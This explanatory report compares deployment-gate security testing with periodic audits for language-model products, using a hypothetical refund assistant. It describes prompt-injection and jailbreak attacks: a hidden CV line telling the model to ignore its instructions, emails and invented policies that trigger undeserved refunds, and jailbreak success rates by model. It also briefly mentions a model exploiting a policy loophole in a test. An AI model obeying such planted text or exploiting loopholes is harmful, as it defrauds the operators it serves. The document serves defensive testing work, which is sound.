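# Security Testing of AI Behaviour as a Deployment Gate, Compared with Periodic Audits

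## AI systems, release pipelines and two ways of scheduling security tests

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use them to build products that answer customers, summarise documents or carry out tasks in other software. These products also give attackers a new method of attack, because carefully chosen text can lead the system to disclose data or take an action its operator never intended. To find such weaknesses early, a team can run behavioural security tests, which attack the running system and check its outputs and actions rather than inspecting its code.

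Teams differ in when they run security tests. Some run them automatically at every release and use a deployment gate, a step that stops any release that fails. Others rely on periodic audits, in which people independent of the team examine the system, typically every quarter or year. A company can do both, but time and money spent on one can't be spent on the other, so it helps to know what each is good for.

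### An assistant that issues refunds

A hypothetical online shop uses a language model as its customer support assistant. The assistant reads customers' email, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The shop's team changes the assistant's instructions about 100 times a year and its model four times. An outside firm audits the assistant once a year.

Assistants like this are common enough to serve as standard examples. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, uses a retail support agent with tools for looking up and refunding orders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a test in which an agent must handle a frustrated customer's refund, verify the customer's identity and keep the payment under a limit. Researchers use τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a simulated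 user talks to the agent about orders, returns and exchanges, and the agent must follow explicit rules, including refund policies.

The model is only one part of such a system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also includes prompts, retrieval components, memory, tools, monitoring and the human operators. For the shop, five parts matter most. The model produces the text, and the shop probably rents it from a provider. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before any user input. It might run to two pages on tone, refund limits and when to call in a person. Retrieved documents are texts, such as the returns policy, that the software looks up and places beside the customer's message. Tools are functions that the model can call, one to fetch an order and another to pay out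 money. Filters are separate checks that screen the model's input and output. A change to any of these parts can alter the assistant's behaviour, so a release can happen without a change to the code.

Tools make the biggest difference to security. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

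A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a customer asks the refund assistant for a cruel poem about a named courier, and the assistant declines. The customer then says the poem is for a school play, and the assistant writes it. Little harm follows, but the customer's own message has defeated a safeguard.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a document. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains a line, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model reads this line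 along with the rest of the CV.

The two attacks overlap, since an injected instruction can also be meant to break a model's safety rules. They are especially hard to tell apart for the refund assistant, because every incoming email is both a request it is supposed to serve and text from a stranger.

The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title explains why prompt injection is so hard to prevent. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command somewhere such as a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favour the operator's instructions or by marking the email as data.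 But David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises designers to limit what a successful attack could do.

One rule he recommends is to reduce the system's privileges, whenever it processes someone's text, to those of that person. A model that reads email from outsiders would then have no access to privileged tools. Applied strictly, the rule would take away the refund tool from the shop's assistant, and that tool is much of the reason for having the assistant. A shop that keeps the tool accepts some remaining risk and needs a way to measure it.

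An attack doesn't have to look like a command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, describes a buyer who submits evidence in a dispute and cites a refund policy that does not exist. The agent still resolves the dispute, but pays too much. The researchers built 90 cases of this general kind, in three simulated settings, where planted content tries to alter a decision that its source has no authority to make. These attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time against undefended agents. A defence that controls the agent's use of tools only reduced this to 15.4%. The small difference makes sense because a fraudulent claim and an honest one typically call for the same tools, and the attacker manipulates a value such as the amount.

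### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A conventional software test supplies a fixed input and compares the result with a known answer. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the security firm NVISO, gives the example of a discount function that must return 10 whenever it is given 100. Developers can still test parts of an AI product this way, such as the login page or the limit on requests per minute. The model's output is harder to test because it varies between runs and often has no single correct form.

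In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an AI agent's score varies between runs with the same settings. They gave 500 programming tasks to agents built from three models and two sets of surrounding software, and ran every combination ten times at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words). The gap between an agent's best and worst scores at the same settings ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

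Results varied between runs even at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory remove chance. One agent at this setting solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. Bjarnason and colleagues point to the infrastructure that runs the models, where arithmetic rounding and the batching of requests can change which word is chosen. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and the small early differences grew into different solutions. These were programming tasks, not attacks, but similar infrastructure serves models in other products, so there is little reason to expect a support assistant to be more consistent.

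The same malicious email can therefore fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. If an attack works one time in twenty, a test that tries it once will miss it 95% of the time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares this to "flaky" software tests, which pass and fail without any change to the software. When such a test fails, the team may be unable to tell whether the cause is a real defect or random sampling.

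Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. The difficulty of determining whether an observed behaviour is correct is known in software testing as the oracle problem. Much of the variation in a model's output is harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of the same code per experiment at temperature zero, and all of them were correct. A test that required one exact text would have rejected nearly every version because of its variable names or comments.

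A test that expects one fixed answer can also mislead when the system does something unexpected. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a simulated flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Customers might call this good service, but a shop whose assistant finds loopholes in the refund policy may well call it a security hole. A test for the refund assistant therefore has to state what must not happen, such as a refund larger than the order, however the reply is worded.

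A team also cannot list every attack in advance. NVISO describes a chatbot whose developers had one firm rule, that it must never reveal its system prompt. They tested it against known jailbreak patterns and launched it. Two days later, a user extracted the prompt with a variation that the automated tests had never included. NVISO does not name the team, so the story is an anecdote, but it shows how much such a failure differs from an ordinary bug, since nothing crashed and the software answered text with text as usual.

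Tests of this kind are still scarce. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of tests addressed security, performance, resilience or similar qualities. Security accounted for the largest part of that share.

### Pipelines and gates

Software teams usually release changes through a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, a series of automated steps that build, test and deploy each change. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a reference pipeline in *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a draft guide to building security into software development.

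Suppose someone at the shop adds a sentence to the system prompt to allow refunds for late parcels. A colleague reviews the edit, and the pipeline combines it with the rest of the assistant into an installable package. The pipeline then starts a temporary copy of the assistant, tests it and discards it. If the tests pass, the pipeline installs the new version for real customers. The team watches for problems and can return to the old version if something breaks.

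NIST places checks, which it calls control gates, between these stages, and a change must pass them before it moves on. A conventional gate might look for passwords left in the code by mistake. A gate for behavioural security sends attacks, such as emails with planted instructions, to the temporary copy and stops the release if the results break a rule the team set beforehand. The late-parcel sentence might look fine to the colleague who reviewed it but make the assistant easier to talk into a false refund. The gate is meant to catch this before customers see the new version.

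A gate can keep people involved in the release decision. NIST's draft advises using automated controls to support manual authorisation of a release, not replace it. OpenAI's guide tells developers to run their evaluations on every change, which means at least 104 times a year for the refund assistant.

### Penetration tests and audits

A penetration test is a time-limited attempt by human experts to break into a system, ending in a report. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* says that testers mimic real attacks, often with real attackers' tools, and mostly look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. The British government's manual *Vulnerability and penetration testing* says the report should explain how severe the weaknesses are and how easily an attacker could exploit them. It tells public services to bring in a third party before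 they open to the public or handle real user data. It also warns against relying on outsiders alone, since a team's own tests cost less and can happen more often.

An audit is broader and need not involve any attack. NIST's glossary describes an *audit* as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. The shop's auditors might check who is allowed to raise the refund limit and whether the records show that staff followed that rule. They might also commission a penetration test as part of the evidence. Audits can be internal or external, but the shop's auditor is an outside firm.

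Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* reproduces the NCSC's comparison of penetration testing to a financial audit. A finance team tracks income and spending day to day, and an outside auditor checks that the team's processes are good enough. A penetration test should likewise check how well an organisation finds and manages its own security weaknesses, rather than be its main way of finding them. This assumes that the organisation already does that work day to day.

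Some organisations already combine tests at fixed intervals with tests triggered by events. In *Penetration testing*, the UK Health Security Agency requires its teams to have an independent penetration test before a system's first release, at least once a year after that, and after any significant change to the architecture. It also recommends automated testing tools in the pipeline. It is not obvious how such a rule applies to the refund assistant. Replacing the model might count as a significant architectural change, but adding a sentence to the system prompt almost certainly would not.

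The shop makes about 100 changes to the prompt and four to the model each year. Spread evenly, that is one change every three and a half days, so the version the auditors examine each year will probably be replaced within a week. The gate tests every version, but it uses tests prepared in advance and involves no outside expert. Which problems can each method find that the other cannot?

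## What counts as a release when behaviour changes without new code

The refund assistant's 104 changes a year include only those that the shop's team makes to the prompt and the model. A colleague in the warehouse may also rewrite the returns policy that the assistant looks up, and the provider may alter the model without telling its customers. Either change could make the assistant easier to trick without any new code. For security testing, it makes sense to treat any change that can alter the deployed system's behaviour as a release, whoever makes it.

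The word "can" is there because nobody knows before a test whether a change has made an attack easier. If only changes that had this effect counted as releases, the team would need the test result to decide whether to test.

| Change | Example at the shop | How it can affect an attack |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The team switches to another provider | Different training leaves different weak points |
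| Point upgrade | The team moves from version 5 to 5.1 | The name barely changes, but the model does |
| System prompt edit | A new sentence allows refunds for late parcels | Attackers gain a new pretext |
| New tool or permission | The refund limit rises from £50 to £200 | A successful attack costs more |
| Changed retrieval index | Someone uploads a new returns policy | New text, possibly hostile, reaches the model |
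| Changed filter | The team loosens a filter that blocks honest complaints | Some attacks now get through |
| Changed sampling or reasoning setting | The team shortens the model's reasoning to save money | Rare replies may become common |
| Provider's silent update | The provider alters the model behind the same name | Any of the above, without notice |
| Forced migration | The provider retires the model | As for a new model, on the provider's timetable |

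A wider permission is easy to overlook because the model behaves as before. If the shop raises the refund limit to £200, the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that succeed) may not change, but each success can cost four times as much. A team that watches only that rate would see no difference.

Natanzi and Tang note that attackers get past filters by changing a message's format, alphabet or language while keeping its meaning. A replacement filter may therefore catch more attacks overall but miss some that the old one stopped.

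### What one point upgrade changed

Point upgrades seem like the safest way to change a model because the new version comes from the same provider and usually does better on benchmarks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested how well three Anthropic models resist jailbreaks. The models were Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The study started with 7,826 harmful intents, which are short descriptions of things a model should refuse to help with, in ten categories such as cybersecurity, economic crime and child safety. Another language model, the attacker, turned each intent into a jailbreak.

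All three models faced two attack methods. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker wraps the request in a plausible justification and gets a single try. In tree search, the attacker writes several versions, reads the replies, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones, for up to three rounds. An attempt here means one intent tried with one method, however many prompts that took, so each model faced 15,652 attempts.

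A fast scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attack. Five models, each from a different company (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, Qwen3.8 Max, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra Pro), then judged every flagged reply. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five found the reply genuinely harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
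| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model was the easiest to break. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the overall attack success rate tripled, and the rate for persuasion rose about eighteenfold. Part of the difference arises because Fable 5 gave an empty reply, which can't be harmful, in nearly half of the attempts. Among attempts that got an answer, success rates for the three models were fairly close under tree search, but the gap remained under persuasion.

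Franco also ran two older kinds of attack on some of the models. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it into pieces, almost never worked, succeeding in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 of the same number on Fable 5. An iterative method, in which the attacker rewrites the same prompt after each refusal, succeeded in 7.66% of attempts on Opus 4.8. Franco tried neither on Fable 5.1 at scale, so the three-way comparison excludes them.

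Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter than the other four judges, confirming 20.0% of the flagged replies while they confirmed between 58% and 67%. Franco therefore recalculated the results for every possible threshold, from one judge's vote to all five. Fable 5 was the most robust model at every threshold, but the order of the other two varies. Opus 4.8 does worst if one vote is enough, at 10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1, while Fable 5.1 does worst if all five judges must agree, at 4.11% against 1.37% for Opus 4.8.

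A more serious problem is that the attacker also changed. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with an uncensored version of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, but attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with an uncensored version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the increase may therefore come from a better attacker rather than a weaker target. Franco gives three reasons to doubt that this explains the whole increase. First, a stronger attacker should do better with both methods, but most of the increase was in persuasion. Second, a stronger attacker should not make a target appear safer, yet Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety under tree search. Third, the two attackers are similar in size and origin.

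The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. One-shot persuasion gets no feedback, so it depends on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can recover from a poor first draft. A better writer may well gain most at persuasion. Franco also switched attackers because the older one was no longer the strongest available. The study concludes that the direction of the change is defensible but its size is uncertain. That seems about right, though even the direction would be more secure with one more experiment. Franco has not run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question.

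There are other limits to applying these numbers to a product. Franco attacked the models without an operator's filters or tools, and used jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, so the percentages don't show how often the refund assistant would pay a false claim. They are also lower bounds, because the panel never saw harmful replies that the scorer had missed. People checked only small samples of the verdicts.

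Suppose the shop's auditors examined the assistant running on Fable 5, and the shop then moved to Fable 5.1. Their findings would carry over only if the new model resisted every kind of attack at least as well as the old one. In Franco's data, persuasion on criminal and economic intents succeeded 0.5% of the time against Fable 5 and 15.7% against Fable 5.1. The success rate of tree search on child-safety intents fell from 10.17% to 5.49%, although Franco also changed the scorer for those runs, which may account for some of the fall. Because the rates moved in both directions, no single correction can update the old findings, and operators could not have predicted either change from the version number. Franco advises operators to repeat the evaluation for every version and every category of harm.

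Research on the security of AI-written code supports the same advice. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) examined 380,800 programs written by 32 models from seven families. Newer models wrote more secure code overall, but the newest proprietary ones made memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. These are flaws in the models' code and don't show how well the models themselves resist attack. Still, an assessment inherited from an earlier model would miss particular weaknesses that return while the average improves, and the researchers advise developers to rerun security checks after each model change.

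### Prompt edits and sampling settings

The shop edits its prompt 25 times as often as it changes its model, but there is little evidence on how much a typical edit affects attacks. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025), a study of small models, found that the choice of system prompt changed how well both attacks and defences worked. The researchers therefore held the prompts fixed, which is sensible in an experiment but impossible for a shop whose refund rules keep changing.

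*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) analyses each pairing of a model and a system prompt as a separate variant. The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 100 system prompts of the kinds that real products use, including personas, tone instructions, topic limits and explicit safety rules. They sent 2,622 attack prompts to each variant. A gate should also test each pairing, because the shop deploys the model and prompt together. But the 100 prompts were written for different purposes and vary far more than two versions of the shop's prompt, so the experiment is a poor guide to the effect of the late-parcel sentence.

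Few researchers have checked whether such differences exceed chance. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed three years of jailbreak papers and found that only about 5% used statistical tests to examine how attack success varies with the prompt. For now, the shop has to measure the risk of a one-sentence edit rather than look it up.

Sampling settings matter because an attacker can repeat the same request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) drew 100 responses to each harmful request, without rewording it, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. The success rate was 100% when judged by a simple keyword rule and 50% when judged by a Qwen3 model. The difference suggests that keyword rules can overstate success, but even the lower figure shows how much an attacker can gain from repetition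 alone. Changing how varied the replies are, or how long the model reasons before it answers, can raise or lower those odds.

### Pinned versions and names that move

A company that uses a provider's model in its product selects the model by name. Some names are pinned versions, which always refer to the same stored model. Others are aliases, which the provider can switch to a newer model at any time. The company therefore controls when upgrades happen only if it uses a pinned version.

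A model's name doesn't always show whether it is pinned to one version or is an alias that can move to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, written when aliases were still standard, said that they typically moved within a week of a new version and recommended full version names for production. Google offers a "latest" name that switches with every release after two weeks' notice by email, and says its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the name gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and for developers on 28 May 2026 without changing its name.

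Even a dated model name has not always guaranteed that the model stays the same. In May 2025 Google released an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Kilpatrick (2025) described in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* as better at coding. The announcement, as quoted by 9to5Google, added that the version dated 03-25 "now points to the most recent version (05-06)" and that developers didn't need to do anything. Many developers were angry, and one reported in the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* that requests that had taken 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Others replied that Google had always reserved the right to change preview models. A later forum reply, in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, said that the May version now pointed to a newer model too.

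One developer in the first thread posted a log in which the software requested the March model but the reply carried the May model's label. As a simple precaution, the shop can record the version label on each reply and raise an alarm when it changes.

A model's behaviour can change while its pinned name stays the same. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) behind a pinned name, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, and this occasionally affects its behaviour slightly. Bugs in these components can have larger effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs in 2025 degraded the replies of Anthropic's models for weeks before anyone noticed, and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

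Pinning also stops working once the provider retires the old model to make room for a new one. Providers usually warn developers first. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, for example, lists a notice from 2 June 2026 that the company would remove several image models on 1 December. Under the policy in Google's *model versions*, a request to a retired model's name typically returns an error. An error is disruptive, but the shop would notice it at once. One developer in the Gemini thread preferred an outage to spending hours working out why an application had started to behave differently.

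Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advises customers to test newer models well before the retirement date. Early testing is also important for a team with a gate because blocking the new model won't keep the old one running. If the replacement fails its security tests in the last week, the shop has to fix the prompt in a hurry, remove the refund tool or look for another provider.

### Detecting silent changes from outside

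Repeating a full set of tests every hour would reveal many silent changes, but it gets expensive. DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A business could easily pay that for one model, but the much larger set of attacks in a security suite might cost too much to run as often. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper ways to detect changes.

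*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for detecting changes in a model by repeatedly sending it the single letter "x" and asking for one token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely each candidate token was. These numbers vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares the average of 24 hourly readings with that of the next 24 and raises an alarm only when the difference is far outside the usual range. In laboratory tests, the log probabilities were sensitive enough to reveal a single step of further training. Hourly checks of one model cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method.

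The researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which many competing companies serve. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The count therefore relies on statistical evidence that the providers have not confirmed.

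In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a method that detects changes to a model from its text alone. It doesn't need log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. The method searches for inputs where two tokens are practically tied, so that small numerical differences between runs decide which one appears, even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time. The method samples each input 50 times as a reference and later repeats it three times to check for a change.

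Three repeats are a small sample. If two outputs are equally likely, all three repeats will match by chance a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), even if nothing has changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the results over five inputs and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, most of them serving inexpensive models. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of the eight changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Monitoring an endpoint hourly with this method would cost about $0.52 a year.

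These detectors can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become easier to attack. The shop could run its full set of security tests when a detector raises an alarm, much as the researchers suggest using an alarm to start a deeper investigation. The absence of an alarm is less useful, because if a provider loosens a safety classifier that acts only on harmful requests, the reply to the letter "x" will probably stay the same. To notice that kind of change, the shop would need to repeat some actual attacks on a schedule, even in weeks when nobody on its team has changed anything.

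### The Grok prompt edit of May 2025

Changes made inside the company can also escape testing. Early on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so even in response to questions about a baseball player's salary and how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but admitted that someone had bypassed it, in a statement reproduced in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

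A gate covers only the changes that pass through it, so better tests would not have helped xAI if the person who made the edit could skip them. The company's remedies addressed access and detection instead. According to Engadget, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and set up a team to monitor around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. xAI had already blamed an employee's unapproved edit for another incident that February. Chauvin and colleagues count a third incident in 2025, which xAI attributed to a bad update.

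Natanzi and Tang list insiders with access to prompts and deployment settings among the attackers, and recommend approval workflows and separation of duties. At the shop, this could mean that only the pipeline can write to the live prompt, while a separate program regularly compares that prompt with the last version that passed the gate. Emergencies need an exception, because if the assistant starts paying false claims on a Sunday night, someone must be able to switch off the refund tool immediately. A reasonable compromise is to let staff remove permissions without waiting for a test, but require a test before they add any.

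### One new document and other hard cases

Suppose an employee adds a page about returning damaged lamps to the retrieval index. The page is meant to change what the assistant tells customers, so it meets the definition of a release. It could also do harm if a supplier wrote it and hid an instruction in it, or if it states a false refund rule, like the invented policy in the Amazon study by Zhang and colleagues. But a shop that adds forty pages a day can't run its full security suite for each one.

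The shop can instead run the full suite with hostile pages already in the index. If the assistant handles them safely, the team has some evidence of how it will handle hostile pages added later, and each new page needs only a quick check of its author, any hidden text and any change to the refund terms. The full suite runs again when the shop changes who may add pages or how the software selects them. This is a compromise, because no set of test pages can represent every hostile page. A page that changes the refund terms should still go through the full gate, because it has the same effect as a prompt edit.

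A customer's email is also text that the model reads, but it is an input and not a release, because its influence normally ends with the conversation. Memory makes this distinction less clear, because if the assistant saves a note that a certain customer never needs a receipt, one email can influence every later conversation with that customer. The shop can hardly treat each saved note as a release, but its tests can include attacks that plant a note in one conversation and exploit it in another.

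A code change counts as a release if it affects what the model reads or what it can do. Shortening long emails before the model receives them therefore counts, even if the developer regards it as housekeeping. A new colour for the chat window doesn't, because it affects neither.

Returning to an earlier version is also a release, because that version may have passed its tests with a model or an index that the shop has since replaced. When something is badly wrong, the team should roll back first and test immediately afterwards. To know whether an old result still applies, the shop needs to store the exact model name, prompt, tool permissions, index version, filters and settings with each result. If any of these differs from the live system, the result belongs to a different release.

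## What a behavioural security test measures

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a stranger's email can get the assistant to pay a refund nobody is owed. A tester creates a fake order for a £30 lamp that arrived on time, and sends a copy of the assistant an email claiming that a supervisor has already approved a £200 refund. If the copy pays, the attack has succeeded.

This test has five parts. The attacker's goal is the undeserved refund, and the entry point is the customer's email. The attack input is the exact wording of that email. The system state is everything else that could affect the outcome, such as the model, the system prompt, the order record, the refund limit and any earlier messages. The success criterion is the rule for deciding whether the attacker achieved the goal. In this test, any payment on an order that doesn't qualify for a refund counts as success.

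Testers often leave some of these parts vague. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies go straight from a loose idea such as "safety" to a list of prompts and a percentage. One benchmark they examined lists a request for tips on using adult dating apps as a harmful prompt. There is nothing wrong with answering that request, but the benchmark counts an answer as a successful attack.

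The entry point of an attack can matter as much as its wording. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put identical attack text either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the returned data and 74.6% through the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% through the data and 6.8% through the description. Across the 13 models tested, changing the entry point reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 possible pairs. Most models differed much less between entry points than these two, but the results support testing each entry point an attacker can reach. The shop writes its own tool descriptions, but strangers can write emails and perhaps order notes or supplier pages.

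The system state includes what the assistant has been asked to do. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeed much more often when a user lets the content decide the action ("deal with this email") than when the user specifies it ("refund this order in full"). They also assume that the user is trustworthy and that only the material the agent reads might be hostile. The refund assistant is more exposed because its instructions arrive in strangers' emails, so the content decides the action and the person giving the instructions may be hostile.

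### What other kinds of test miss

A code scanner checks source code for known mistakes. It can't predict how a model will react to a persuasive email, because nobody wrote that reaction into the code. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* demonstrates the problem with a deliberately weak chatbot that had tools for checking the weather, fetching documents and sending email. Ordinary users were allowed to use only the weather tool, but the software relied on the model to enforce this. When a test message claimed to come from a new member of the procurement team and asked for a file of airline contract rates, the chatbot supplied what it said were the contents. The tools returned invented data, so nothing real leaked. A code review might have found the missing permission check, but testers have to attack the chatbot to measure how often the model refuses forbidden requests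 without it.

A quality evaluation measures how well the assistant handles ordinary requests. An assistant could get a perfect score and still pay anyone who mentions a supervisor's approval, because honest customers rarely mention it and the evaluation is therefore unlikely to test for it.

Tests of the bare model usually send it harmful requests, such as asking for help with a crime, and check that it refuses. A model that refuses all of these may still pay a £200 refund because of instructions in an email. Refunds are not harmful in themselves, and paying them is the job the shop gave the model, so this payment is wrong only because of the order record and the shop's rules. Testing the bare model can also make the product look less secure than it is, because a refund limit in the payment software may stop an attack that works on the model.

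### Checks for an observable effect

The simplest way to check whether an attack succeeded is to look for an event that software can recognise. A tester can plant a made-up voucher code in the system prompt and search the replies for it, or compare the payments the assistant makes with a list of orders that qualify for them. These checks cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result on the same evidence.

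They are also narrow. A simple search misses the voucher code if the assistant spells it backwards. If the assistant promises a refund in writing but never calls the payment tool, the payment log shows nothing wrong, even though the shop now has an angry customer who was promised a refund.

A check can also be too strict about what counts as a completed attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, uses two criteria. The strict one counts an attack only if the agent completes the attacker's action with the right details. The relaxed one also counts attempts with wrong or missing details. An assistant that tries to send money to a mistyped account passes the strict test, but it has still obeyed the attacker, and the next attack may have the correct account number.

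The alternative is a judge, usually another language model, which reads the exchange and decides whether the attack worked. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) compares a model judge with a code-based checker. The judge gave higher scores for privacy leaks, where the evidence may be spread across files, tool calls and replies. The checker was more competitive where an attack left a concrete trace, such as a command the agent ran.

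A team can combine the two. *ACEA* (2026) describes a testing system in which testers declare in advance what evidence would prove success. If that evidence appears, it decides the result, and a model judges only the cases that the evidence can't decide. For the refund assistant, the payment log could show whether money moved, and the model could check for improper promises.

### How often judges are wrong

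In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several published judging methods on the same 330 replies to jailbreak attempts. People had labelled each reply, marking it as a success only if the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy, precision and recall.

| Who or what judged | Successes counted | Attack success rate | Verdicts matching the human labels |
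|---|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 73 | 22% | – |
| I-FSJ (keywords, then a safety classifier) | 0 | 0% | 78% |
| HarmBench (model with a judging prompt) | 112 | 34% | 80% |
| PastTense (model scoring harm and compliance) | 138 | 42% | 69% |
| JailbreakRadar | 305 | 92% | 29% |
| JailMeter | 74 | 22% | 97% |

The attack success rate measured from the same replies ranges from 0% to 92%, depending on the judge. The judge that found no successes still agreed with people 78% of the time, because most of the attacks had failed. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a judge. A team needs to know what share of real successes the judge catches and what share of failed attacks it wrongly flags.

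Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since JailbreakRadar's method tends to count any willing reply as a successful jailbreak, while the human labellers wanted a complete answer. JailMeter also had an advantage because its developers chose the criterion and labelled the replies themselves. They had removed obvious refusals, which made the task harder for every method.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on more than 6,000 replies to attacks and found that they did little better than guessing on a balanced sample. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the easy cases. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), versions of two of the same judges gave attack success rates within about 8 percentage points of the human figure. The best judge, which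 combined several model roles, came within 0.34 points. Probably both results are right, and judges handle clear refusals and clear compliance well but do badly on the replies in between. Xu and colleagues report that judges can be misled by surface cues such as "sure", or by harmful content inside a fictional story.

A panel of judges like Franco's can reduce errors peculiar to one judge, but not errors that all of them share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some kinds of request on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

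Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these errors:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose 2% of attacks on the refund assistant succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. The measured rate will be 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.7%. That is more than three times the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies are false alarms. When successes are rare, people should read the flagged replies before anyone acts on the measured rate.

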